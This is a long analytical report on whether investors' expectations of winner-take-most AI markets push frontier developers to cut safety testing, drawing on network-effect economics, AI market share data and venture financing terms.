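# Do investor expectations of winner-take-most AI markets push developers to cut safety corners?

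## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly have to choose between launching a new model and testing it further. Suppose a company can launch now or spend two more months testing whether its model will help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and a rival with a comparable model is a few weeks behind. The extra testing could uncover a dangerous flaw, but the delay could also give the rival the customers and the next large investment.

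Many investors in AI companies expect a winner-take-most market, where a single firm ends up with most of the profit. If they are right, coming second is worth far less than coming first, and delaying a launch by two months for testing could mean losing much of that profit. Because these investors supply the money, their expectation may lead developers to launch earlier, test less or accept more risk than they otherwise would.

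Both critics and company heads have voiced versions of this claim. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) called an outright race "to win market share and attract investor cash" a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Karpf was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Neither measured the effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied instead on economic theory and studies of other fields. The case therefore has to be built from separate pieces of evidence.

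### Four links

The claim is a chain:

1. Investors expect most of the profit to go to one firm.
2. That belief changes the terms on which a developer gets money.
3. Managers then put a higher value on speed.
4. Precautions shrink.

Any of the four links can fail separately, so the whole chain can be improbable even if each link is plausible. If each link had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be only about 41 percent. If a link failed, that would not show that developers are careful, because they might be hasty for reasons unrelated to investors.

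### How developers get money

Young technology companies often start on venture capital, which is money that a specialised fund pays into a private company in exchange for part of its ownership. The fund profits when it sells that stake, usually years later. Each time the company raises venture capital, it and its investors agree on a valuation, which is a price for the whole firm. An investor who pays $10 billion for a tenth of a company values it at $100 billion.

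A developer's valuation is mostly a guess about the future, so it depends on whether investors expect a winner-take-most market. In an invented example, investors think the winner will be worth $5 trillion and any loser $100 billion. A developer with a 30 percent chance of winning is then worth about $1.57 trillion, and one with a 20 percent chance about $1.08 trillion, so a ten-point fall in the chance of winning lowers the valuation by $490 billion. If investors instead expect first place to be worth $1.5 trillion and second place $1.2 trillion, the same fall lowers it by $30 billion, even though the technology is the same.

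Companies dread a "down round", in which they raise money at a lower valuation than before. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argued that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a similar problem by December 2026. In Pejic's view, public investors would probably value OpenAI far below the $1.25 trillion it had last sought privately, which would leave it short of cash and damage its story about AI. This is a commentator's forecast, but it illustrates how a valuation can put pressure on a company before anyone has sold a share.

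An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these sales, and its *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains the paperwork. The company files a registration statement, typically on Form S-1, which consists mostly of a prospectus describing the business and the terms of the sale. The prospectus has a section on risk factors, which are the things management believes could significantly affect the business or an investment in its shares.

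That definition limits what a filing such as Anthropic's prospectus can prove about safety. It covers risks to the company and its investors, so a danger to the public matters there mainly if it could lead to a lawsuit, a ban or lost sales. A warning about pressure from rivals also doesn't show how managers responded to it. The SEC's staff review the disclosure but don't guarantee that it is complete or accurate.

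A public company must publish financial statements every quarter. Some founders still keep control through a dual-class share structure, in which their shares carry more votes than those sold to the public.

### Where the chain could break

Investors do not all expect a single winner. *AI's winner-take-all era is over*, an article from the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, describes winner-take-all as the prevailing assumption but disputes it, arguing that fierce competition makes it hard for any laboratory to become the clear leader. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported in April that many in the industry were betting on several winners. One investor told Axios that a single dominant laboratory would be the bigger concern, but that investor has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and so has an obvious reason to think so. Whether AI markets will tip, meaning that a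 small lead grows until one product dominates, is a separate question, because investors can act on a mistaken belief.

Winner-take-most expectations could instead give developers more power over funding terms, because investors who think they have found the winner will compete to fund it. S&P Global (2026) described a select group of AI laboratories continuing to receive very large venture rounds. Axios recounted that when the OpenAI investor Brad Gerstner asked about revenue projections, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered to help find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. That reply suggests Altman did not feel he had to satisfy Gerstner. But developers also take on enormous financial commitments. Anthropic agreed to $517 billion in commitments for computing capacity in the eleven months through August 2026, according to figures that Randall (2026) cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO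 paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. A company with obligations that large needs the confidence of investors in general, even if it does not need any particular one.

Managers may also refuse to pass the pressure on. In 2023 Altman said he wanted to keep OpenAI private partly because he expected it to make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely" (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). In September 2026 he ruled out a listing that year, calling the timing "ill-advised" because of safety concerns, and said OpenAI felt no pressure to list (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). By then the company had paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*).

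The pauses are the better evidence here, because a developer gives something up by pausing. The delayed listing also has a more ordinary explanation. Ma noted that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, when a top consideration was the offering by Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. Fortune (2026) had pointed out in January that once OpenAI is listed, shareholders' wish for quarterly results could complicate its mission of developing safe AI.

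Finally, managers who want speed can get it without cutting safety work, for example by hiring more testers or dropping a feature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the pessimistic case, in which a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The 2025 report allowed for an opposing incentive, since a risky release can damage users' trust and the company's reputation. Competition can even raise safety spending among some firms, as in Tsoy's (2026) model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*.

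### What counts as cutting a corner

In this report, a firm cuts a safety corner when it skips, shortens or weakens a precaution that it would have taken without the pressure in question. The definition follows the wording of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can cause AI companies to invest less in responsible development "than they otherwise would". Their idea of a precaution is broad and includes testing a system's safety and security during development, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay a launch or abandon a project.

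To tell whether pressure made a firm cut a corner, we compare what the firm did with what it would have done without that pressure. Three companies might all skip the two months of testing and launch immediately, and their launches would look identical from outside. The first had scheduled the tests but cancelled them because its next funding round depended on a launch, so it cut a corner under investor pressure. The second also cancelled scheduled tests, but it did so for fear of losing customers to the rival. Its investors were content to wait, so it cut a corner under competitive pressure instead. The third never thought the tests worth doing and would have launched immediately in any circumstances. It may be the most dangerous of the three, but not because of its investors.

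Real cases are also hard to interpret. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had reduced the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days by April 2025. A reduction that large is a good reason to suspect that OpenAI cut corners, but to establish this, an investigator would need to know whether the shorter tests checked less or just ran faster. To blame investors, the investigator would also need to know what OpenAI would have done if its investors had been more patient.

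Accidents pose the same problem, because whether a firm harms anyone depends on luck as well as care. The crashes of self-driving cars run by Uber and Cruise are therefore not enough on their own to establish why the precautions failed.

A slow launch does not prove that a developer was careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competitive pressure may affect evaluation and safety margins as well as the timing of deployment. For example, a developer could keep its launch date but move half its testers to other work. Extra time also helps only if researchers can use it productively. Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, whereas current models give them a great deal to study.

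The definition does not cover whether the firm's usual precautions were good enough, so a firm could cut no corners and still be unsafe. Much of the harm from an AI accident would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people outside the decision. Askell and colleagues observe that even a company guaranteed to be first could be expected to invest in safety only as far as regulators, courts and customers made it worthwhile.

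### Other reasons to hurry

The summary line of *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing with each other and with China while racing towards public offerings. These are three explanations for haste, and only the public offerings concern investors directly.

Founders may simply want to win, even without pressure from impatient shareholders. Futurism quoted Altman as saying that it is good to "be paranoid and act quickly" when a competitive threat emerges, and that such pushes are part of "making sure that we win in our space".

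Rivalry between states is another motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that governments increasingly treat AI as strategically important and may hesitate to impose safety measures that they think other countries will not match. Some executives share the concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November sequel to the September essay, Amodei (2026) insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

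Customers also put pressure on developers. Business leaders told Axios that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. A developer with an outdated model can therefore lose revenue quickly, regardless of who its investors are.

Competition for staff is harder to classify. Fortune noted that a coming IPO can attract recruits because they may receive shares they can sell soon after the listing. To that extent, competition for staff is one way investors' expectations reach a company. But this competition can also reward caution. Amodei described asking new hires who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. He said those companies then became more interested in the practice.

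Some people also believe that a more careful firm should lead, because someone will build the technology anyway and a cautious leader can move the rest of the industry towards better habits. Amodei holds a version of this view but concedes that, while a leader has more influence over its rivals' practices, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that acts on this belief could hurry even without pressure from investors.

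### Evidence that could tell them apart

The clearest test would be a change in funding terms while the technology and the rivals' behavior stayed the same. Suppose an investor rewrites a contract so that the next payment depends on a launch by June, and the developer promptly cuts its planned testing from eight weeks to three. If competitors have done nothing new and the model is no easier to test, investor pressure is the natural explanation. If instead a rival launches unexpectedly and the developer cuts testing while its funding terms stay the same, the rivalry itself is the cause.

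Investors choose companies as well as influence them, and a fund that wants speed will look for founders who were already in a hurry. Finding that the best-funded developers are also the hastiest would therefore be weak evidence that investors made them hasty, unless their haste grew after they received the money.

Comparing companies can help assess some of the rival explanations. Fear of China affects every American developer, so it cannot easily explain why a developer that depends on outside money would test less than one that funds itself. Google, which can draw on its search and cloud businesses, is the obvious comparison for OpenAI. The match is imperfect because Google also has shareholders and sells AI through products that OpenAI lacks.

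Anthropic's stock market listing in late 2026 offers something closer to a before-and-after test, because OpenAI remained private. According to Pejic, Anthropic raised $107 billion through the IPO and a private placement. The effect on safety could go either way. That much cash could give Anthropic more time for testing, but quarterly reporting could make delays more painful. Other things were also changing. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and in the same essay he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Any of these could explain a change in Anthropic's testing after the listing.

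Internal records would help more, such as a board paper that gives the date of a funding round as the reason for shortening a test. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a company can call for restraint without practising it. Randall reported that AI-related shares around the world fell on the Monday after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, so investors did not simply ignore the calls. But the equity analyst Gil Luria doubted that investors would necessarily see the calls as a negative, since the companies were not offering to stop training models or to stop using more computing power.

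Even clear proof of investor pressure would not show that winner-take-most expectations caused it. Shareholders can be impatient for other reasons, such as wanting a profit this quarter, even in markets where nobody expects a single winner. If winner-take-most expectations do cause the pressure, it should be strongest from investors who have staked everything on one developer and weaker from those who hold stakes in two, like the investor who spoke to Axios.

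## When a market tips to one firm, and whether AI markets do

An investor who expects one AI company to take most of the profit is predicting that the market will tip. Economists have studied tipping since the 1980s, mostly in telephones, computers and video games, and they broadly agree on what causes it. Judged by those causes, the market for general-purpose AI models shows few signs of tipping so far, but investors who expect a single winner could still be right if one argument about AI research is correct.

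### What makes a lead grow

The best-known cause of tipping is a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, separated direct effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because each new subscriber is another person to call, while personal computers have an indirect effect because more buyers attract more software. In their model, customers have to guess how many others will choose the same product before they choose it themselves. Depending on those guesses, a market where firms have identical products and costs can end up with one seller or several. If customers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which makes it dominant.

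Compatibility between products removes the advantage of size that can tip a market to one firm. A telephone customer who can call every company's subscribers has no reason to care which company is largest. In Katz and Shapiro's model, when all products work together, the only outcome is that identical firms split the market equally. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where society would gain from it.

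Switching costs, such as moving files or retraining staff, tie customers to an earlier choice, but on their own they don't necessarily help the leader. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains that a firm with many captive customers, if it must charge everyone the same price, earns more by keeping that price high than by cutting it to attract newcomers, so its share tends to shrink. Network effects change this, because captive customers then also make the product more attractive to newcomers. According to the paper, contests between incompatible networks are unstable at first, when a good offer or a random event can swing them, but then tip to monopoly, after which a new firm finds it hard to enter. Firms therefore compete hardest at the start, often with very low prices.

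The winning firm may not have the best product. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), which applies this literature to language models, cites the economist Brian Arthur's 1989 work on increasing returns for the point that early events can lock a market into an inferior technology.

Economies of scale give larger firms lower costs per customer. If training a model costs $10 billion, a firm with 500 million customers has to recover $20 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover $100. Vipra and Korinek (2024) expected such economies to push the market for the most capable models towards concentration, but expected intense competition among less capable ones. A smaller firm can survive its higher cost per customer as long as investors cover the difference, so the effect of scale economies depends unusually heavily on what investors believe.

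Finally, a firm can learn from its users' data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user. Learning across users, as when data from every driver's phone improves the traffic predictions in Google Maps, can make a firm's lead grow. When a product learns within one user, as a thermostat does when it adapts to its owner, this creates a switching cost, because a rival's product would have to start learning again.

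In their basic model, learning also has a limit, beyond which more data adds nothing. Suppose an established product is worth 10 to customers before any learning and data can add at most 4, while a newcomer's is worth 12 and data can add at most 3. Once both firms have learned all they can, the newcomer's product is worth 15 and the established one 14. The newcomer may win customers even before then by selling at a loss while it catches up. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, Hagiu and Wright wrote that many executives and investors assume customer data can give an unbeatable edge, and that this assumption is wrong more often than not.

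### A worked example

Two equally good products, A and B, compete at the same price. Customers range from those who strongly prefer A to those who strongly prefer B, and t measures how strong these preferences are. Each customer also values a product more if many people used it in the last period, and b measures how strong this network benefit is.

Place customers on a line from 0 to 1, with A at one end and B at the other. If A's last share was s, a customer at point x gets b·s − t·x from choosing A and b·(1 − s) − t·(1 − x) from choosing B. Everyone to the left of the customer who is indifferent chooses A, so that customer's position is A's new share. Setting the two values equal gives:

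new share − ½ = (b/t) × (old share − ½)

A's lead over an even split is multiplied each period by b/t, the network benefit divided by the strength of tastes. The lead fades if b/t is below 1 and grows until A has everyone if b/t is above 1.

Multi-homing, or using several competing products at once, weakens the network benefit. Suppose 40 percent of customers use both products and count fully towards both networks. They add equally to each network, so only the other 60 percent can make one larger than the other. The effective b falls to 60 percent of its original value, so a b/t of 1.5 becomes 0.9.

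| Case | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b/t = 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 52.5% | 51% | Even split |
| b/t = 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 72.5% | 84% | A takes the market |
| b/t = 1.5, but 40% use both products | 60% | 59% | 58% | 57% | Even split, slowly |

In the last row the shares are of customers who use only one product.

A firm with a better product can also hold a large share of a market that hasn't tipped. If b/t is 0.5 and A's quality advantage is worth 0.2t to every customer, A's share settles at 70 percent. If B then catches up in quality, A's share falls to 60 percent in the next period and 55 percent in the one after. An investor therefore can't tell from a 70 percent share alone whether the market has tipped, but can tell from what happens to that share after a rival catches up.

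Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2008), in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, used data on 1990s video game consoles to compare a market in which more owners attracted more games with an imagined version that had no such network effect. In their simulations, the network effect raised the leading console's expected share by at least 23 percentage points after 25 months. Expectations mattered a great deal, since the market tipped only when consumers gave substantial weight to the future. The model assumed that each household bought at most one console, which rules out the multi-homing that is common in AI.

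### General-purpose models

Chatbots probably have small network effects, since one person's use improves another's answers only to the extent that the developer learns from it. Businesses have somewhat more reason to stay with one model or choose a popular one, because they build software around a model's features. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes this kind of lock-in, but also the growing use of software that routes requests among several models, which makes switching easier.

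Tastes in models seem to differ a lot. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it took usage mainly from Anthropic's own previous model and had no obvious effect on competitors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular even after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost less than half as much per unit of input and scored 73 percent on a coding benchmark against Claude's 60 percent. This may be partly because Google had rationed the early version of Gemini. Fradkin also mentions branding and better integration with coding tools, though integration would be a switching cost rather than a taste.

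*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found that the top model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each held the largest share at some point during 2025, and none of December's top ten models had existed ten months earlier. New models could hardly have displaced old ones so fast if being popular last month were a big advantage in itself. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed for switching between models, so they probably switch more than most.

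Many businesses that pay for AI directly also use more than one provider. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks which AI companies its American customers pay. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of these customers paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 56.8 percent paid for any AI (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The first two figures add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of the customers, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies.

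Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but that most of these firms still gave more than 90 percent of their usage to a single model. If the network benefit comes from usage, multi-homing of this kind weakens it only slightly. In the worked example, if half the customers use both products but give 90 percent of their usage to a favourite, b falls by only a tenth, so a market with a b/t of 1.5 would still tip. This kind of multi-homing is better evidence that switching is easy than that multi-homing would keep a strong network effect from tipping the market.

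Anthropic's lead over OpenAI among Ramp's customers has stayed small. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) put Anthropic ahead by 41 percent to 39 percent in May, and described businesses as moving easily between models according to performance, price and rules on data. By October the gap had widened to about four points. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX, rose by 2.2 points that month to 6.3 percent, and Kharazian expected a three-way race. But these figures measure customer numbers rather than revenue, and Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If those few customers all switched to the same firm, revenue could tip while the customer counts barely changed.

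The evidence on consumers is more mixed. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT, which still had over a billion monthly users. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) described a consumer market that was both growing and splintering. Yet *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that 95% of the people who reached a website from an AI assistant in August came from ChatGPT, and less than 3% from Gemini. This is a poor measure of market share, because clicks depend on how prominently an assistant displays links as well as on how many people use it. The traffic could still matter for profit if a developer wants to sell advertising.

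Users may also be growing more loyal. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reported that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website had risen from 25 percent to 45 percent. This could be because the product has improved or because it has become harder to switch, for instance if the assistant has learned a user's habits. Only difficulty in switching would protect Anthropic from a rival with a better model.

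Prices show that competition is weakest among premium models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with equal test scores, but their share of usage never reached 30 percent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) found that prices fell steeply for cheap and mid-range models but followed no clear trend for flagship models. The economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts a similar division, with low-value users moving to cheap open models and high-value users staying with premium ones. In October, Ramp's customers spent 69.5 percent of their AI budgets on Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models. A winner could therefore earn large profits from premium models, but at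 least two companies are selling them.

Du also calculated a standard index of concentration, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly like going from two equal firms to five. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* had described a consensus that concentration was high, because few companies can afford to train large models. The two findings are compatible, because high training costs can limit the frontier to a handful of companies without determining which of them wins. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition among the leaders.

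Even if no model developer dominates the market, a few firms could still take much of the profit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would gain whichever models succeeded, because developers rent computing power from them and many customers use AI through software they control. Microsoft was also entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. In January 2025, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sent the chipmaker Nvidia's shares down by nearly 17 percent in one day, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. If the institute is right, investors betting on OpenAI or Anthropic to win may be putting their money in the wrong part of the industry.

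### Could AI research make a lead permanent?

All of this evidence concerns customers. Another argument for a single winner is based on how AI is developed. If AI can do AI research, the developer with the best model can use it to build a better one, which does better research in turn, and a lead of a few months grows until nobody can catch up. The leader would not need any network effect, because its product would be better and keep improving.

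Using AI to speed up research does not by itself widen a leader's lead, since rivals can do the same. Suppose the leader's technology scores 110 and the follower's 100. If AI lets both improve by 50 percent a year, the leader stays 10 percent ahead. Its percentage lead grows only if better AI also raises the rate of improvement. Suppose that rate is proportional to a firm's score, so a firm at 100 improves by 50 percent a year and a firm at 200 by 100 percent. The leader is then 14 percent ahead after one year, 20 percent after two and 34 percent after three. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. If research also needs large experiments, computing power may limit its pace, and a well-funded follower can buy more computing power.

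Followers can also copy the leader. The AI Now Institute noted a widespread belief that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, a technique called distillation. Staff move between companies and take ideas with them. A leader could limit copying by keeping its best model for internal research, but it would then earn nothing from selling that model and would need investors willing to wait.

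A technical lead might also be worth less than it seems. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers relied on models close to the frontier, but that considerably less intelligent models dominated role-play and translation. This suggests that for many purposes customers won't pay for the best model. The argument is weaker if the leader's research also makes its cheap models better than everyone else's.

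The market data up to late 2026 can't settle whether one company will gain a permanent lead. Amodei's remark that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer is consistent with one company pulling ahead, but equally consistent with several speeding up together. SpaceXAI's gains in October are slight evidence against a permanent lead, although businesses may have chosen it for its price. An investor can act on the possibility of a permanent lead without thinking it likely. If such a lead were worth $20 trillion, a 5 percent chance of it would add $1 trillion to a company's value.

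### Robotaxis

A robotaxi service, which carries paying passengers in self-driving cars, has a clearer network effect than a chatbot. More riders support more cars, and more cars mean shorter waits. But the benefit shrinks as the fleet grows. If cars are scattered at random over a city, a fleet has to be four times as large to halve the average distance to the nearest one. Going from 100 cars to 400 might cut a wait from eight minutes to four, which most riders would notice. Going from 1,600 to 6,400 would cut it from two minutes to one. A second company with a reasonably large fleet can therefore offer nearly the same service. The effect is also local, since cars in Phoenix don't shorten waits in London.

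Ride-hailing with human drivers suggests that a company can keep a large lead for years even when its customers can easily switch. Riders can keep two apps on their phones, and Morningstar's *Uber May Pick Up Investors, Along With Riders, in Its IPO* (2018) saw no switching costs for riders or drivers. It still forecast that Uber's network effect and early start would raise its share of the ride-hailing market from 29 percent in 2017 to nearly 50 percent by 2022. When a campaign to delete Uber's app spread in early 2017, Lyft and other rivals grew faster in New York, although Uber's growth soon recovered. In 2018 Uber still provided more than five times as many daily trips there as Lyft.

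Robotaxis differ from ride-hailing in ways that make tipping less likely in some respects and more likely in others. An operator that owns its cars doesn't have to attract drivers, so a rival with enough money can buy a dense fleet and offer short waits from the start. But the driving software costs a great deal to develop, and Hagiu and Wright list autonomous vehicles among the products that improve with customers' data, so a company whose cars have met more unusual situations may drive more safely. Several companies can share each city if safety stops improving noticeably after a number of miles they can all reach, but the company with the most miles stays ahead if its software keeps improving from rare events. On balance, the theory favours a few large operators, with different leaders in different cities, over a single worldwide winner. If only one company had software good enough to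 operate, the market would appear to have tipped, but that could change as soon as a second company caught up.

### What investors say they expect

Some professional investors and analysts talk as though AI will have one main winner, but they have changed their minds about which company it will be. In December 2025, *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount* (Vlastelica, 2025) quoted Brett Ewing, a market strategist, calling OpenAI "the golden child earlier this year". Brian Colello, a Morningstar analyst, described a growing sense that Google's parent, Alphabet, could become "the dominant AI model builder". He said investors would have given that title to OpenAI a couple of months earlier.

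The share prices of partner companies followed a similar pattern. A group of companies connected to OpenAI had gained 74 percent in 2025, while a group connected to Alphabet had gained 146 percent. Investors were also worried about how OpenAI would pay for its commitments, so the difference doesn't only reflect who they thought would win. A year later, Pejic said Anthropic's stock market listing had created a two-company race, and Kharazian suggested that SpaceXAI could be the next Anthropic.

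Developers may share investors' winner-take-most expectations. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) asserts that frontier companies expect whoever builds the most capable general model to capture the vast majority of the market. Foundation Capital and the investors who told Axios they were backing several companies show that this belief is far from universal. Venture funds have a separate reason to look for a single huge success, since most of their gains come from a few investments.

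If investors' favourite changes within months, that is evidence against the view that the market has already tipped. Such changes may also put more pressure on developers than a settled ranking would. Vlastelica traced the doubts about OpenAI to the mixed reception of its GPT-5 model in August 2025 and the warm reception of Google's new Gemini model in November. After the Gemini release, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other projects. He was responding to a better rival product, and perhaps not to investors, but a developer watching these events could reasonably conclude that one release can win or lose investors' favour.

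Investors' belief that a market will tip can change developers' behavior even if it is false. In the worked example, suppose that b/t is really 0.5, so that every lead fades, but investors think it is 1.5. A developer launches two months early and raises its market share from 50 to 60 percent. Investors expect that share to grow to 100 percent and value the company accordingly, so it sells new stock at a high price. Its market share then drifts back towards 50 percent, but the company keeps the money it raised, so it still gains from launching early.

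A false belief that the market will tip to one firm could also become partly true if investors with enough money act on it. Smaller developers can match the leader's spending on training only while investors fund them. If most investors decided that one company had won and stopped funding the others, they would have to train smaller models or stop competing at the frontier. The favoured company would then have fewer rivals, even though customers had always been free to switch.

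## How investors' beliefs reach a developer's decisions

Investors decide which founders get money, when the next instalment arrives and who gets paid first when the company is sold. These decisions can make a risky plan more attractive to the people running the company, even though investors rarely set launch dates or testing periods themselves. Most research on these channels covers ordinary startups, so it is better evidence of how investors could influence a frontier developer than of how they have done so.

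### Do investors restrain founders or push them?

For about thirty years, most scholars treated venture capitalists as monitors. Founders know more about their company than investors do, and they may waste investors' money or stop working hard. Investors therefore pay them mainly in shares, release money in stages and sit on the board, where they can spot trouble and replace a poor chief executive. If this view is right, an active investor should make a reckless founder more careful.

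In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argued that this account "gets risk backward" and that investors usually want more risk than founders do. The main reason is power-law returns, where one or two investments produce most of a fund's gains. This was already true of the pioneering fund ARD, which made most of its gains over a quarter of a century from a single company, Digital Equipment Corporation, according to Pollman's *Adventure Capital*. In more recent data that Broughman and Wansley cite, about 6 percent of investments generated about 60 percent of returns, and the most successful funds had more losing investments than other funds. A fund that puts equal amounts into 20 startups and loses everything on 19 still triples its money if the last one returns 60 times the investment.

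Fund managers also typically keep 20 percent of the profits without sharing in the losses. The pension funds and universities that invest in these funds hold many other assets. But a founder may have almost all their wealth in one company, so a gamble that makes sense for the fund can frighten the founder.

Broughman and Wansley think founders and investors settle their differences over risk with an unwritten bargain. Founders pursue a high-risk plan, and in return investors let them sell some shares early, leave them in charge when the company struggles and help them find something else if it fails.

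### Choosing founders

Funds that prefer founders who are already in a hurry can choose from many startups. A survey cited in Wansley's *Moonshots* (2022) found that the average venture firm screens 200 startups a year and invests in four. But Broughman and Wansley doubt that selecting such founders is enough, because funding only the boldest would exclude many promising companies, and most startups have several founders, some of whom are likely to be cautious.

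Some evidence suggests that deal terms matter as well as the people. In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled fraud cases involving 614 American startups. Among newly public companies, those with venture backing were 54 percent more likely to face fraud charges than comparable companies without it. How a company was governed predicted fraud better than its founders' personal traits did, and fraud was more common where founders had favorable contracts or had raised their first round in a hot market. This fits the idea of a bargain, but it also fits the simpler idea that nobody was watching the companies. These findings also concern fraud, which is different from shortening a safety test.

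### Staged financing

Venture investors usually provide enough money for the next twelve to twenty-four months and agree with the founders on milestones to reach before the next round. If the company misses them, its investors can refuse to provide more money or to vouch for it to anyone else.

A developer's need for new funding can limit how long it tests a model. Suppose a developer has eight months of cash, can't raise more until it launches a model, and then needs three months to arrange the round. It must launch within five months. If the model is ready after four, the developer has time for one more month of testing but not two, even if its managers and investors all agree that two would be better.

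Investors' belief in a winner-take-most market can affect which milestones they ask a developer to meet. An investor who expects one company to take most of the market will want evidence of a lead, such as a launch or a jump in users, while one who expects several companies to prosper has more reason to accept slower progress towards a good product.

Broughman and Wansley give an example of an aggressive target. Parker Conrad, chief executive of the insurance startup Zenefits, planned to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014. A venture capitalist on his board replied that the number should be five times higher. Zenefits also let people sell insurance without the licences the law required, until regulators in Washington state began to investigate. Broughman and Wansley suggest that pressure to hit milestones leads startups to neglect the wrong risks, but they offer no record of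 a manager skipping the licences to meet the hiring target.

The threat to withhold money works best on a company that can't fund its growth from its earnings. A startup that loses money on every customer has to keep going back to investors. Frontier developers' computing commitments make them similarly dependent, even if Altman could brush off Gerstner.

### Why preferred stock rewards a gamble

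Venture capitalists usually buy preferred stock, which typically lets them recover their investment before founders and employees receive anything from a sale. Suppose investors put $20 million into a startup and the founders own 60 percent of the shares. The table compares ordinary shares with "participating" preferred stock, whose owners take back their $20 million and then share in the rest.

| Sale price | Founders receive, if investors hold ordinary shares | Founders receive, if investors hold preferred stock |
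|---|---|---|
| $20m | $12m | Nothing |
| $50m | $30m | $18m |
| $150m | $90m | $78m |

When investors hold preferred stock, the founders' shares behave like a stock option, a right to buy a share at a fixed price. An option is worthless if the share stays below that price and gains value as the share rises above it. Its owner therefore benefits from uncertainty, because very good outcomes pay more while very bad ones cost no more than mediocre ones.

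Broughman and Wansley show how this can change a founder's plan. In their example, a startup that needs $20 million can follow a cautious strategy, which makes it worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million with equal probability, for an average of $33 million. It can also follow a risky strategy, which has a 50% chance of leaving it worthless, a 25% chance of making it worth $50 million and a 25% chance of making it worth $150 million, for an average of $50 million. They assume that the founder dislikes risk, so that four times as much money is only twice as good to the founder.

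If the investors hold ordinary shares, this founder prefers the cautious strategy, which always pays something. If they hold preferred stock, the cautious strategy pays the founder nothing when the company is worth $12 million or $20 million. The founder then has much less to lose by choosing the risky strategy, and prefers it.

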